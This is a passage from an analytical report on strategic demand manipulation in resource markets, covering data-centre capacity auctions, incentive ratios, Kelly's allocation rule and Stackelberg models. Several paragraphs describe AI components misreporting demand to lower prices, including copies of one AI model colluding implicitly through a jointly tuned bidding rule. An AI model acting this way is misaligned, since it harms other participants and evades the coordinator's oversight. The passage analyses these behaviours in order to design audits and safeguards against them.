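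These figures measure the effect of size rather than market power. A buyer using market power would hold back demand to lower the price, but here demand from data centres raised it. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027/2028, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres came from facilities not yet built. Some may never be built, since developers often ask several utilities for a connection. A former Google senior director, quoted by RTO Insider, suggested that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres. Duplicate requests inflate the forecast and raise the price, which does not benefit a future buyer of power.

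The monitor's July slides on data centres attribute the cost to the centres' load and do not accuse any buyer of manipulation, although the monitor did conclude that the capacity auctions were "not competitive", in significant part because of forecast data-centre demand, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. For the separate energy market, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reports competitive results for the first nine months of the year. That is weaker evidence about buyers than it sounds, because screening for market power concentrates on sellers. The structural test in PJM's *2026/2027 Third Incremental Auction Results*, for example, applies to offers from existing power plants.

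High demand can also give sellers market power. In the table of suppliers, all three became pivotal once demand rose from 65 to 100 MW. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), a review of the engineering research, warns that capacity markets become more vulnerable to market power when spare capacity is short. An aggressive demand forecast can create that shortage in the auction before any of the new demand arrives.

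When an auction reaches its price cap, each buyer's marginal effect on the price can be zero even though the buyers together account for billions of dollars. The auction for 2028/2029 reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day and still bought 6,831 MW less than PJM's reliability target, according to Phillips. The shortage was so deep that removing one data centre from the forecast would probably have left the price unchanged, while removing all of them would have lowered it a great deal.

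The monitor wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers do not pay for it. In November 2026 it joined consumer advocates in urging PJM to postpone the December auction until the forecast excludes data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). PJM's board refused. According to Phillips, it argued that buying less capacity would harm reliability and that the cap would keep consumers' costs from rising further. PJM also points out that customers who have fixed their costs in advance do not pay the auction price, so the headline totals overstate what people pay.

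Where supply can expand, the same demand may do little harm or even help. *AI for AI* (2026) models the Texas market and finds that data-centre growth at the grid operator's projected pace would roughly double the average wholesale price within a decade if no new supply appeared. It also cites an estimate that data centres slightly lowered average household rates over 2015–2024 by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. But supply may not keep up on its own. In the model, each new power plant lowers the price its owner earns on its other plants, so a large owner gradually stops building even while demand keeps growing.

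## When many participants make influence negligible

The main defence of price-taking depends on having many participants. If thousands of components share a resource, even a component that works out how it affects the price can gain hardly anything by exploiting that effect, so nobody has to impose price-taking as a rule.

### From two components to N

Suppose N components each have the same private cost as before, (z − 1)², and capacity grows with their number to N/2. If all of them take the price as given, the price still settles at 1. Each component receives half a unit and bears a total cost of 3/4.

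Now let component 1 choose z while each of the others demands 1 − λ/2. The price settles when

z + (N − 1)(1 − λ/2) = N/2, so λ = (N − 2 + 2z)/(N − 1).

Component 1's price impact is therefore 2/(N − 1). If it cuts its demand to 1/2 − ε, the price falls to 1 − 2ε/(N − 1), and its private cost plus payment becomes

(1/2 + ε)² + (1/2 − ε)(1 − 2ε/(N − 1)) = 3/4 − ε/(N − 1) + ε²(N + 1)/(N − 1).

This is lowest at ε = 1/(2(N + 1)). The best demand is then N/(2(N + 1)), and the gain over honest behaviour is 1/(4(N² − 1)).

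| N | Best demand | Price | Gain | Gain as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.990 | 0.0025 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.9999 | 0.000025 | 0.0033% |

The gain falls with the square of N. With ten times as many components, each has about a tenth of the price impact and the cut worth making is about a tenth as large, so the gain is about a hundredth as large.

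The damage shrinks too. With ten components, the manipulation raises their combined private cost of 2.5 by 0.0023. The coordinator's receipts fall by 0.05, or 1%. That loss is 20 times the manipulator's gain, and most of the money goes to the bystanders, as it did with two components.

### General results and their conditions

For whole economies with many goods, Postlewaite and Roberts's result holds if the economy grows by replication, with every original consumer gaining the same number of duplicates. It also holds if the growing economies approach one in which equilibrium prices vary continuously, so that a small change in demand cannot make them jump.

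Jumps matter because even a tiny component can trigger one when a price is about to jump. Suppose N components each want up to two chips, at any price up to 10 credits per chip, and 2N − 1 chips are available. If all of them report their demand honestly, demand exceeds supply by one chip at every price below 10, so the price rises to 10 and no component gains from buying. If one component asks for only one chip instead, demand equals supply at a price of zero, and that component gains 10 credits by getting its chip for free, however large N is.

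To exploit the jump, the component has to know that demand is exactly one chip too high. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a criterion that accounts for this uncertainty. It assumes that the other participants' reports are independent draws from the same distribution, and requires honest reporting to come within an arbitrarily small margin of the best report, on average, in a large enough market. If 100 other components each ask for one or two chips at random, the chance that their total equals any particular number is at most 8%. With 10,000 components, it is at most 0.8%. In the remaining cases, the cut achieves nothing or gives up a chip that would have been free.

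Some rules fail this test no matter how many participants there are. For example, if every winner pays its own bid, a bidder can gain by lowering its bid towards the lowest winning bid.

Honest reporting is exactly optimal in the idealised limit that Hammond (1998) considers, where a smooth exchange economy has a continuum of infinitely small agents. In a finite market, a small incentive to misreport generally remains.

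### How far a fixed budget can stretch

The gain is also limited in markets of any size when components buy with fixed budgets. Economists call such a market a Fisher market if the goods are divisible and the buyers' money, like the artificial credits described earlier, has no other use. Buyers report their preferences, and the coordinator computes the prices at which everything sells and all the money is spent.

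The incentive ratio is the highest utility a buyer can get by misreporting, divided by the utility it gets by reporting honestly, in the worst case over everyone else's preferences and budgets. A ratio of 1 means the market is incentive-compatible. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves the following limits.

| Buyers' preferences | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Substitutes: a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another | 2 |
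| Substitutes whose utility also scales with quantity, for a buyer with a fraction b of all the money | 2 − b |
| Cobb–Douglas: each buyer spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each good | e^(1/e), about 1.445 |
| Leontief: each buyer needs the goods in fixed proportions | 2 |
| Piecewise linear, without the substitutes condition | No limit |

The example from Adsul and colleagues, in which buyer 1 raised its payoff from 10 to 11 by claiming values of 5 and 15, belongs to the first two rows. Buyer 1 holds half the credits, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.5, and its best misreport reaches only 1.105. Buyer 1 gets this by reporting buyer 2's values, 3 and 10, which brings the prices to 4.62 and 15.38. If ties are broken in its favor, buyer 1 gets all of the first good and spends its remaining 5.38 credits on 35% of the second, for a payoff of 10 + 3 × 0.35 = 11.05.

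Buyer 2's payoff falls to 6.5, and Buyer 2 cannot raise it by lying in return. Adsul and colleagues show that in a two-buyer market, this kind of imitation is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the imitator a higher payoff. Another equilibrium gives both buyers the same payoffs as honest reporting, so strategic reporting does not always change the outcome.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a buyer can get close to a ratio of 2. The buyer has 1 credit out of 100 and values the first good at 1 and the second at 99. The other buyer has 99 credits and cares almost exclusively about the second good. With honest reports, the prices are 1 and 99, and the small buyer spends its credit on all of the first good, for a utility of 1. If it copies the other buyer's preferences, the first good's price drops to 0.01. It still gets all of that good and has 0.99 credits left for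 the second, which adds 0.98 to its utility.

The small buyer has only 1% of the money, but it is the sole buyer of the first good. Chen and colleagues also note that a buyer with a large budget has less room to multiply its utility, because it already receives so much. The limit of 2 − b therefore falls as budgets grow. Because the ratio measures relative gain, a small buyer can have a high ratio while doing little harm to others. The small buyer in this example takes less than 1% of the second good from its rival.

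A similar trick produces the Cobb–Douglas limit. Suppose a small buyer that reports honestly would spend 37% of its budget on a popular good and the rest on one that hardly anybody else wants. If it claims to want almost nothing but the popular good, it can spend nearly its whole budget there and get 2.72 times as much, while its few remaining credits still buy nearly all of the unpopular good. Its utility is proportional to the amount of the popular good raised to the power 0.37, so it rises by a factor of 2.72^0.37, or 1.445. More generally, a good that would get a fraction α of the budget under honest reporting can contribute a factor of at most (1/α)^α, which is highest at α = 1/e, about 0.37.

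Leontief preferences resemble the needs of computing jobs that use chips and memory in fixed proportions. In another example from the same paper, buyer 1 has two thirds of the credits and needs 2/3 of a unit of chips and 1/3 of a unit of memory for each unit of work. Buyer 2 has the other third of the credits and needs 1/3 of a unit of chips and 2/3 of a unit of memory. One unit of each resource is available, and honest reports let both buyers complete one unit of work. If buyer 1 claims to need 5/9 of a unit of chips and 4/9 of a unit of memory, memory becomes the scarce resource and chips become free. Buyer 1 then completes 5/4 units of work and buyer 2 completes only 1/2. Buyer 1 leaves a quarter of a unit of memory unused, so this manipulation also wastes resources.

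The limits disappear if a buyer needs some minimum of one good before it values anything else. A rival can then drive up the price of that good until the buyer has no credits left for the other good. In Chen and colleagues' example for the last row of the table, a manipulator with 1% of the money multiplies its utility by at least 50.

The limit on the incentive ratio also depends on fixed budgets. Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, found that the ratio has no limit when participants bring goods to trade instead of money, because a misreport can also change what everyone's holdings are worth. Components that swap chips and memory directly therefore lack the protection that credits provide.

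More buyers do not necessarily lower these worst-case limits. Chen, Deng and Zhang proved in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?* that the Leontief limit is the same for two buyers as for any larger number. This is compatible with Postlewaite and Roberts's result because a worst case can include a large market in which one buyer still dominates a good. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016) showed in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* that, for substitutes, the limit on a buyer's gain falls as the buyer's largest share of any single good falls, and that the gain vanishes in large markets.

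### Large buyers in a crowd of small ones

The N-component example shows the same thing if some components act together. Let a fraction s of them choose as a single buyer, while the rest take the price as given. If every member cuts its demand by ε, the price falls by 2εs/(1 − s), and each member's total cost falls by

εs/(1 − s) − ε²(1 + s)/(1 − s).

The best cut is s/(2(1 + s)), and each member gains s²/(4(1 − s²)). Both depend only on the group's share s, not on N. A group of 500 among 1,000 components lowers the price to 2/3 and gains 1/12 per member, the same as one component did against one other.

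A large component with half of all the honest demand keeps its influence even if a thousand small components replace the rest, because they only divide the other half more finely. The economist Weretka objects to treating every trader as negligible, since large institutional traders recognise their own effect on prices. Replication avoids the problem only by adding duplicates of the large participant that compete with it. In Kelly's network pricing, efficiency suffers most when there is one large user among many small ones, and up to a quarter of the achievable value can be lost.

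Having many participants also does not protect a market that local limits divide, as in the example of the data centre in a town with one full power line. If 1,000 components work in 500 pairs, and each pair has its own server with one unit of capacity, every component can still gain 1/12.

Components built on the same AI model may act as one large buyer even if they have different owners, but similar choices alone do not create market power. If each of 500 copies minimises its own cost and treats the other copies' demands as fixed, each can gain only the tiny advantage available to a single component. The copies gain a group advantage when their bidding is chosen with their joint effect in mind, for example when a developer tunes one bidding rule to improve the average result across all of them. When the rule is tested, every copy cuts demand at once and the price falls for all of them,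 so the tuning favours a large cut. This can happen even if the copies never communicate and the developer does not intend any manipulation.

Separate owners would find such a cut harder to sustain. Suppose five of ten components agree to demand 1/3 each, which lowers each one's total cost from 0.75 to 0.667. A member that breaks the agreement and demands 0.524 lowers its own cost further, to 0.616. Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* shows that collusion in a large market generally fails because individual firms are not visible enough, unless extraordinarily precise information is available. Copies that all run the same rule don't need to catch defectors, because changing the rule changes every copy's demand.

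Even among independent owners, buyers may collude more easily than sellers. In Competition Policy International's *CPI Antitrust Chronicle June 2021*, the legal scholar Peter Carstensen argues that buyers gain power at smaller market shares than sellers do and have less incentive to defect from a cartel. Buyer cartels can also include more participants and rely more readily on tacit collusion.

For Fisher markets, the 2016 paper by Chen and colleagues shows that a coalition can multiply its utility by at most 1/(1 − s), where s is its largest share of any good. A coalition with at most a tenth of each good can gain at most about 11%, while one with half of some good might double its utility. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies an allocation rule equivalent to a Fisher market with equal budgets. Under this rule, c buyers who misreport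 together can multiply one member's utility by up to c + 1 without making any other member worse off, but they cannot more than double every member's utility at once. A company that runs many copies and cares mainly about one urgent job could therefore exceed the limit on a single buyer's gain.

### Whether a small gain still matters

An approximate guarantee means that participants can gain only a little by lying, but a determined optimiser may still have reason to lie. Chen and colleagues argue that buyers will report truthfully because a lie that benefits them is hard to find. In their simulations, with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, the best of 1,000 random misreports never raised a buyer's utility by more than 15%, and sometimes none of them helped. But random guessing is a weak way to search over dozens of goods, and an AI component could search far more systematically.

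In the N-component example, software that knows the clearing rule can easily find a profitable cut, because any cut smaller than 1/(N + 1) is profitable and the formula gives the best one. Learning the price impact by experiment is harder. With 100 components, the best cut moves the price by only 0.0001, which ordinary variation in the others' demand would hide. Demanding nothing for one round would move the price by a more visible 0.01, but the component would lose 0.25, as much as the manipulation earns in 10,000 rounds. In a market that clears once a minute, it would recover that loss in about a week, so a patient optimiser might still run the experiment.

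A designer can easily offset so small a gain from manipulation. Suppose the coordinator audits each component in one round out of every 1,000 and compares its demand with its actual workload. With 100 independent components, a fine of just over 0.025, about 3% of a component's total cost in a single round, makes even the best manipulation unprofitable. The designer could just as easily program components to take the price as given. Each owner would forgo a saving of only 0.0033% of its costs, so it would have little reason to remove the instruction.

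Rounding the price is a less reliable remedy. If the coordinator rounds to the nearest hundredth, a cut that would have moved the price by 0.0001 usually changes nothing, but about one time in a hundred it moves the price by 0.01. The average effect is the same, and a component that can tell when the price is near a rounding boundary does better than it would without rounding.

These safeguards have to match the size of the group that acts together. If 500 of 1,000 components follow one jointly tuned rule, the same audits would need a fine of more than 83 per component, over 100 times what each component pays for its share of the resource in a round. A coordinator that based the fine on 1,000 separate buyers would set it far too low.

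## The efficiency loss when every component anticipates the price

In the examples so far, one component or group anticipated its effect on the price while everyone else took the price as given. If every component anticipates its effect and they all cut demand to the same degree, the price falls but the division stays the same, so only the coordinator's receipts shrink. The system loses value when some components cut demand more than others.

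### Kelly's rule with and without anticipation

Researchers have worked out the size of this loss most fully for Frank Kelly's rule for sharing a network link. Each component i submits a payment w_i. The coordinator divides the total of the payments by the capacity C to get the price,

λ = (w_1 + … + w_N)/C,

and component i receives d_i = w_i/λ. A component that makes 30% of the payments gets 30% of the capacity. The payment acts as a very short demand function, since it asks for w/λ units at any price λ, much as a team's bid does in Google's chip market. Unlike Google's credits, though, the payments are money that a component would rather keep.

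This section uses value instead of private cost because it is easier to work with here. Let U(d) be the value a component gets from d units. A price-taking component still buys until its marginal benefit, now U′(d), equals λ, so the earlier proof of efficiency still applies. *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* (Johari, 2004) sets out Kelly's theorem that there is always a price at which these demands fit the capacity.

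A price-anticipating component knows that its own payment is part of the price. If the others pay W in total, it receives Cw/(w + W) units and maximises U(Cw/(w + W)) − w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

U′(d) × CW/(w + W)² = 1.

Since W/(w + W) is 1 − d/C, and (w + W)/C is the price, the condition becomes

U′(d)(1 − d/C) = λ.

A component with a tenth of the capacity stops buying when the last unit is worth 1.11 times the price, and one with half the capacity stops when it is worth twice the price. Large components therefore hold back more than small ones, so the small ones get too much of the resource. Hajek and Gopalakrishnan proved that there is always exactly one Nash equilibrium under this rule when there are two or more components. A lone component has no equilibrium, because any payment above zero buys everything, and so would a smaller one.

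In the two-component example, symmetry still gives each component half a unit, so the division remains efficient. The marginal benefit at that share is 1, so the price falls from 1 to 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. This halves the coordinator's receipts and lowers each component's total cost from 3/4 to 1/2. If a shortage costs the second component three times as much, the shares become 0.37 and 0.63 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, and total private cost rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

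### At least three quarters of the best total

Suppose one unit of a resource is available, and component 1 values it at 1 per unit while component 2 values it at less. The best division gives everything to component 1, for a total value of 1. Johari shows that total value at equilibrium falls furthest below 1 when component 2's value is about 0.41 per unit. Component 1 then gets 71% of the resource, and total value is 0.83.

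The loss grows as more small components compete with a large one. Suppose the large component values the resource at 1 per unit and each of n small ones values it at 1/2.

| Small components, n | Large component's share | Price | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.751 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the limit, the small components bid the price up to 1/2, the most the resource is worth to them. Once the large component has half the capacity, one more unit effectively costs it twice the price, or 1. The unit is worth 1 to it, so it stops there. The other half goes to components that get only half as much value from it, so the total value is a quarter below the maximum. The coordinator collects 1/2 instead of the 1 it would have collected with price-taking, and the large component gains half of the difference.

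Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that under Kelly's rule, with two or more components, total value in equilibrium is at least 3/4 of the maximum. The theorem requires that more of the resource is always worth more, that each further unit adds no more value than the last, and that the value of receiving nothing is not negative.

The proof replaces each component's value curve with its tangent at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium condition involves only the slope at that point, so the equilibrium stays the same. A curve that flattens out lies below its tangent, so the replacement cannot lower the best achievable total. Each tangent starts at or above zero. Sliding it down to start at zero subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium total and the best total, which lowers the ratio of the first to the second. The worst case must therefore have straight-line values.

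With straight lines, the best division gives everything to the component with the highest value per unit. Call that value 1, set C = 1, and let x be that component's share in equilibrium. Its own condition makes the price 1 − x. Nobody else would buy at that price unless a unit were worth at least 1 − x to them, so the others' combined share of 1 − x produces at least (1 − x)² in value. The total is then at least

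x + (1 − x)² = 1 − x(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, give a short proof along these lines.

If the largest share in equilibrium is s, the loss is at most s(1 − s) of the best total. This limit is about 1% when the largest component has 1% of the capacity, 9% when it has 10%, and 25% when it has half. Above one half, the limit falls again because less capacity is left to misallocate. A coordinator can calculate the limit without knowing any value function because it sees every component's share.

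The price has no comparable guarantee. If component 2 values a unit at only 0.01, the equilibrium keeps 99% of the best total, but the price is about 0.01, compared with 1 under price-taking. Another unit of capacity would be worth 1 to component 1, so a coordinator that used the price to decide whether to add capacity would underestimate the benefit about a hundredfold.

### How the loss depends on the rules

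Supply often isn't fixed, and a coordinator can provide more at a rising cost. It then picks the total quantity f at which the price equals marginal cost p(f) and the payments add up to f × p(f). Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, derive the corresponding condition,

U′(d)(1 − βd/f) = p(f), with β = ε/(1 + ε),

where ε is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when output rises 1%. If marginal cost is proportional to output, β is 1/2, and a component that buys half the output stops when its last unit is worth 1.33 times the price, instead of twice.

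Each component thus has less influence than under fixed supply, yet the worst-case loss is larger, at 6 − 4√2, or about 34%. One reason is that some of what a component gives up is never produced, whereas under fixed supply it all goes to other components. The loss is also a percentage of the surplus (total value minus the cost of supply), which is smaller than total value. When Johari and colleagues made marginal cost rise ever more steeply, approaching a hard limit on supply, the worst-case loss returned to 25%.

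Components could also submit quantities and let the total determine the price, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, proved that this rule loses at most a third of the surplus if marginal cost is a straight line. The loss approaches a third when marginal cost equals output, one large component values each unit at 1, and very many small components value each unit at 2/3.

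| | Best outcome | Components submit payments | Components submit quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large component's amount | 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Small components' total | 0 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Price | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Surplus | 0.500 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Loss | 0 | 26% | 33% |

The large component gains more from holding back when the others have fixed their quantities than when they have fixed their payments. If their payments are fixed and the large component cuts its own, their payments buy more than before, and the extra purchases limit the fall in price. If their quantities are fixed, no extra purchases offset the fall.

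Having components choose quantities instead of payments has an advantage in a network, where a component may need capacity on several links at once. Kelly's rule keeps its 3/4 guarantee there only if each component makes a separate payment for every link. Hajek and Yang found that the loss can be arbitrarily high if each component makes a single payment for its whole route. Under Johari and Tsitsiklis's quantity rule, a component needs to know only the total price of each route, and the loss still can't exceed a third.

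The efficiency loss can be much larger when the straight-line condition fails. Suppose the first unit of capacity costs nothing to provide, and marginal cost then climbs steeply, to 100(q − 1) at a total of q. Component 1 values a unit at 1 and component 2 at 0.01, and both submit quantities. In one equilibrium, component 2 takes 0.99 of a unit and component 1 takes 0.01, at a price of zero. If component 1 asked for slightly more, the price would rise on everything it buys, and it would pay more for the extra capacity than that capacity is worth to it. Component 2 has no reason to take less, because its 0.99 is free. The surplus is 2% of the best possible, and a steeper climb would make it smaller. Electricity supply has steps of this kind, such as the one that made the simulated data-centre operator shift only 92 MW of load.

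Harks and Miller (2009), in *Efficiency and stability of Nash equilibria in resource allocation games*, found that smoothing out such kinks restores a weak guarantee. With m components, the equilibrium achieves at least 2/(2m + 1) of the best total, which is 40% for two components and less than 10% for ten. On a smooth curve, the component that values the resource more always takes more of it, so the equilibrium with shares of 0.01 and 0.99 cannot occur.

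When supply is fixed, a coordinator can improve on Kelly's rule. With two components, Kelly's rule guarantees 83% of the best total, while a rule designed by Sanghavi and Hajek guarantees 87.5%. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) describes 87.5% as the best possible guarantee when everyone pays exactly what they bid.

Caragiannis and colleagues get further by separating the bid from the payment. Their coordinator raises each bid to the power 1/α, divides the resource in proportion to the results, and charges everyone the same price per unit. With α = 1, this is Kelly's rule. The guaranteed share of the best total is

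(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²,

or 89% at α = 1/4 and 99% at α = 1/100. A component with half the capacity now stops buying when its last unit is worth 1 + α times the price, so a small α leaves it little reason to hold back.

A small α also makes the division very sensitive to the bids. At α = 0.1, raising a bid by 1%, whether deliberately or by mistake, increases its weight by more than 10%. At α = 0, the rule becomes an auction where the highest bidders split everything equally, and the guarantee no longer holds. If each of n components needs only 1/n of the resource, two of them can outbid the rest and take half each, which reduces the total value to 2/n of the best possible.

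### When buyers and sellers both anticipate

Sellers can hold back too. *Double-Sided Energy Auction* (Faqiry and Das, 2016) studies a small local grid where some homes have solar energy to sell and others want to buy it. Buyers submit payments, sellers submit quantities, and the price λ is total payments divided by total energy offered. A buyer with a share β of purchases stops buying when its marginal benefit falls to λ/(1 − β). A seller with a share α of sales stops selling when keeping one more unit is worth λ(1 − α) to it.

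The two effects multiply. With two equal buyers and two equal sellers, trade stops when another unit would be worth twice the price to a buyer and half the price to a seller, so they don't trade a unit that the buyer values four times as highly as the seller does. A lone seller would collect all the buyers' payments however little it delivered, so it would deliver almost nothing. The loss can therefore reach 100% in a market with one supplier, such as the network-capacity market described earlier.

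To reduce the loss, Faqiry and Das add a virtual participant, run by the coordinator, that both buys and sells. It offers a_0 units and buys the same amount back at the market price, so it needs no energy of its own. Its trades increase the total bought and the total sold, which shrinks everyone else's share of each. If the four real participants trade one unit each and the virtual one trades 8, each real participant's share drops from 1/2 to 1/10, and a buyer's marginal benefit is then only 1.23 times a seller's. Faqiry and Das prove that the loss approaches zero as a_0 grows, and it did so in their simulations of five markets with five to twelve participants.

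The proof holds the virtual participant's payment fixed while a real participant considers changing its bid. But that payment is λa_0, which moves with the price. If the real payments total B and the real sellers offer A units, then

λ(a_0 + A) = λa_0 + B, so λ = B/A,

which is the price without any virtual participant. A component that foresees this adjustment keeps all its influence.

The coordinator could commit to the virtual payment in advance, but then it might not buy back what it sold. With a_0 = 198, a price 1% above the coordinator's forecast would leave it owing about two units of energy it does not have, which is as much as all the real trade in the market.

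### Where the guarantees stop

A small loss of value can mean a large increase in cost. In the example where the components value a unit at 1 and 0.01, suppose that each can use at most one unit and that its private cost is the value of whatever it goes without. The best division then has a total cost of 0.01. In equilibrium the total cost is nearly 0.02, even though total value is only 1% lower.

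The guarantees also don't protect any single component's margin of safety. In the variant of the two-component example with unequal costs, anticipation reduces total value by less than 2%, but the component most harmed by a shortage lacks 0.37 of a unit instead of 0.25. If that component needed at least 0.7 of a unit to respond to an emergency in time, anticipation would leave it with too little, although the price-taking division would have given it enough.

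Fairness is also separate from efficiency. Johari cautions that adding up values in money treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful when participants have different incomes.

Many computing jobs violate the assumption that each further unit adds no more value than the last. A training job that needs every chip in a cluster produces nothing if it gets only 99% of them. Suppose completing the job is worth 1, and two other components value the whole cluster at 0.01 each. Under Kelly's rule any positive payment buys a share, so the job can't get every chip if anyone else bids. It therefore bids nothing, the other two split the cluster, and the total value is 1% of the maximum.

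The bounds apply only at a Nash equilibrium where everyone chooses simultaneously, so they don't cover games where one side moves first. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) gives weaker guarantees for broader kinds of equilibrium and for participants who don't know one another's values.

Whether learning components reach the equilibrium depends on how they learn. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when each component's value grows with the logarithm of its share, repeated play under Kelly's rule converges if all components use the same one of three common methods to adjust their bids. In the paper's simulations, populations that mixed two methods sometimes failed to converge, although average payoffs stayed close to those in equilibrium. Language models have begun to play the same game,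 for example in the experiments in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026).

In simulations by Caragiannis and colleagues, the average total value under Kelly's rule was well below three quarters of the best total. All ten components used a standard learning algorithm. One valued the resource at between 0.9 and 1, and the other nine valued it at no more than 0.1. The average total value was 0.504, although giving everything to the first component would have produced at least 0.9. The average was probably this low because payments in equilibrium are tiny here, so a component that tries a high bid while it is still learning takes most of the resource. With α = 0.1, the average was 0.922.

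Components that bid as one also count as a single component in the theorem. If 50 out of 100 equal components bid as one and get half the capacity, the limit on the loss rises from about 1% to 25%, provided they share that capacity efficiently among themselves. Copies of one AI model that all submit the same bid, whatever their needs, may not share it efficiently, and the theorem doesn't limit the additional loss this causes. If all 100 bid as one, they can always pay less for the same capacity, as a lone component can, and the price falls towards zero.

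## Stackelberg models: one component plans around the others' responses

The guarantees for Kelly's rule hold when every component chooses at the same time. Often, though, one component can set its demand first, and the others then adjust. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of competition in 1934, and models of it are named after him.

### The leader's problem

In a Stackelberg model, a leader chooses first, and a follower sees that choice and makes its best response. The leader's choice has to be a commitment, which is the game theory term for a binding choice. If the leader could revise it later, the follower would respond to the revision it expected instead.

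When the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, the leader's problem is to

maximise u_L(x, y), subject to y maximising u_F(x, y),

where u_L and u_F are the two payoffs. The constraint contains an optimisation of its own, which makes this a bilevel problem. If the follower has several equally good responses, the standard definition assumes that it picks the one the leader prefers. The leader's payoff at the solution is its Stackelberg value. This is never lower than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium choice.

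The leader may also commit to choosing among its actions with fixed probabilities. In an example from *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022), the leader's best single action gives it a payoff of 2, but committing to go left with probability 3/5 and right with probability 2/5 gives it 2.8.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that linear programming solves the leader's problem efficiently when both sides have a finite number of actions. For each possible response, the leader finds the best commitment that would produce it, then chooses the best of these commitments.

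### A quantity game

Two components buy from a supplier whose price per unit, λ, equals the total quantity they buy, x₁ + x₂. Each unit is worth 1 to either component. Component 1's payoff is therefore x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂), and its best reply to a given x₂ is (1 − x₂)/2. Component 2's best reply has the same form.

When the components choose simultaneously, their choices are best replies to each other only if each takes 1/3. If component 1 instead chooses first and plans for component 2's best reply, (1 − x₁)/2, its payoff is x₁(1 − x₁)/2, which is highest at x₁ = 1/2.

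| | Simultaneous play | Component 1 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1's quantity | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Component 2's quantity | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Price | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Component 1's payoff | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Component 2's payoff | 1/9 | 1/16 |

The leader takes more because its own demand raises the price less. In simultaneous play, a component treats the other's quantity as fixed, so it expects the price to rise one for one with its own demand. A leader accounts for the follower cutting back by half a unit for every unit the leader adds, which makes the price rise only half as fast. At a quantity of 1/3, the next unit is worth 1 and costs 2/3, leaving a margin of 1/3. Buying more also raises the price of what the component already buys, which would use up all of that margin in simultaneous play but only half of it for a leader.

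Against price-takers, a leader demands less than its honest amount, as component 1 did when it cut its demand from 1/2 to 1/3 in the two-component example. Whether leading raises or lowers a component's demand depends on the price impact it assumed beforehand. Component 1 had ignored its price impact, so it bought less once it took that impact into account. In the quantity game, each component starts by assuming an impact of 1, but the leader's impact is only 1/2, so the leader buys more.

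Component 1 needs the commitment to keep its advantage. Once component 2 has settled on 1/4, component 1 could raise its payoff from 0.125 to 0.141 by cutting its own demand to 3/8. If component 2 expects that cut, it will demand more than 1/4, and both components will end up at 1/3 again. A software agent can commit by running a fixed bidding rule that its owner reviews once a month, since the others have to plan around that rule between reviews.

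Component 1's lead hurts component 2 but helps the system as a whole. If the price equals the marginal cost of supply, the maximum surplus is 0.5. The surplus is 0.444 when the components choose simultaneously. It rises to 0.469 when component 1 leads, because the total quantity is then closer to the efficient amount.

Leading remains an advantage in larger groups. With N components in this game, simultaneous play gives each of them 1/(N + 1)², while a leader that faces N − 1 strategic followers gets 1/(4N). With ten components, the leader still takes half a unit, each follower takes 1/20, and the leader gets about three times its payoff from simultaneous play. This result requires the leader to have a use for half a unit, so it doesn't apply to a component with a small job, even if that component chooses first.

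### Who leads when a price responds to demand

The coordinator is meant to lead by announcing a price, and the components respond. But the ordinary price update only reacts to excess demand, without looking ahead. A component that can predict the update can therefore lead in effect, by including the coordinator's rule in its own optimisation. Component 1 did this in the two-component example when it worked out that the final price would be 2z₁.

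Power engineers have begun to build models with this reversed order. In *A Bilevel Framework for Data Center-Grid Coordination with DLMPs* (2026), the leader is a company that distributes computing work among several data centres to minimise its electricity bill. The local grid operator, at the lower level, calculates a price for each point on the network. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar bilevel model as popular but difficult to implement, and applies a method for optimising over a trained neural network to the same scheduling problem.

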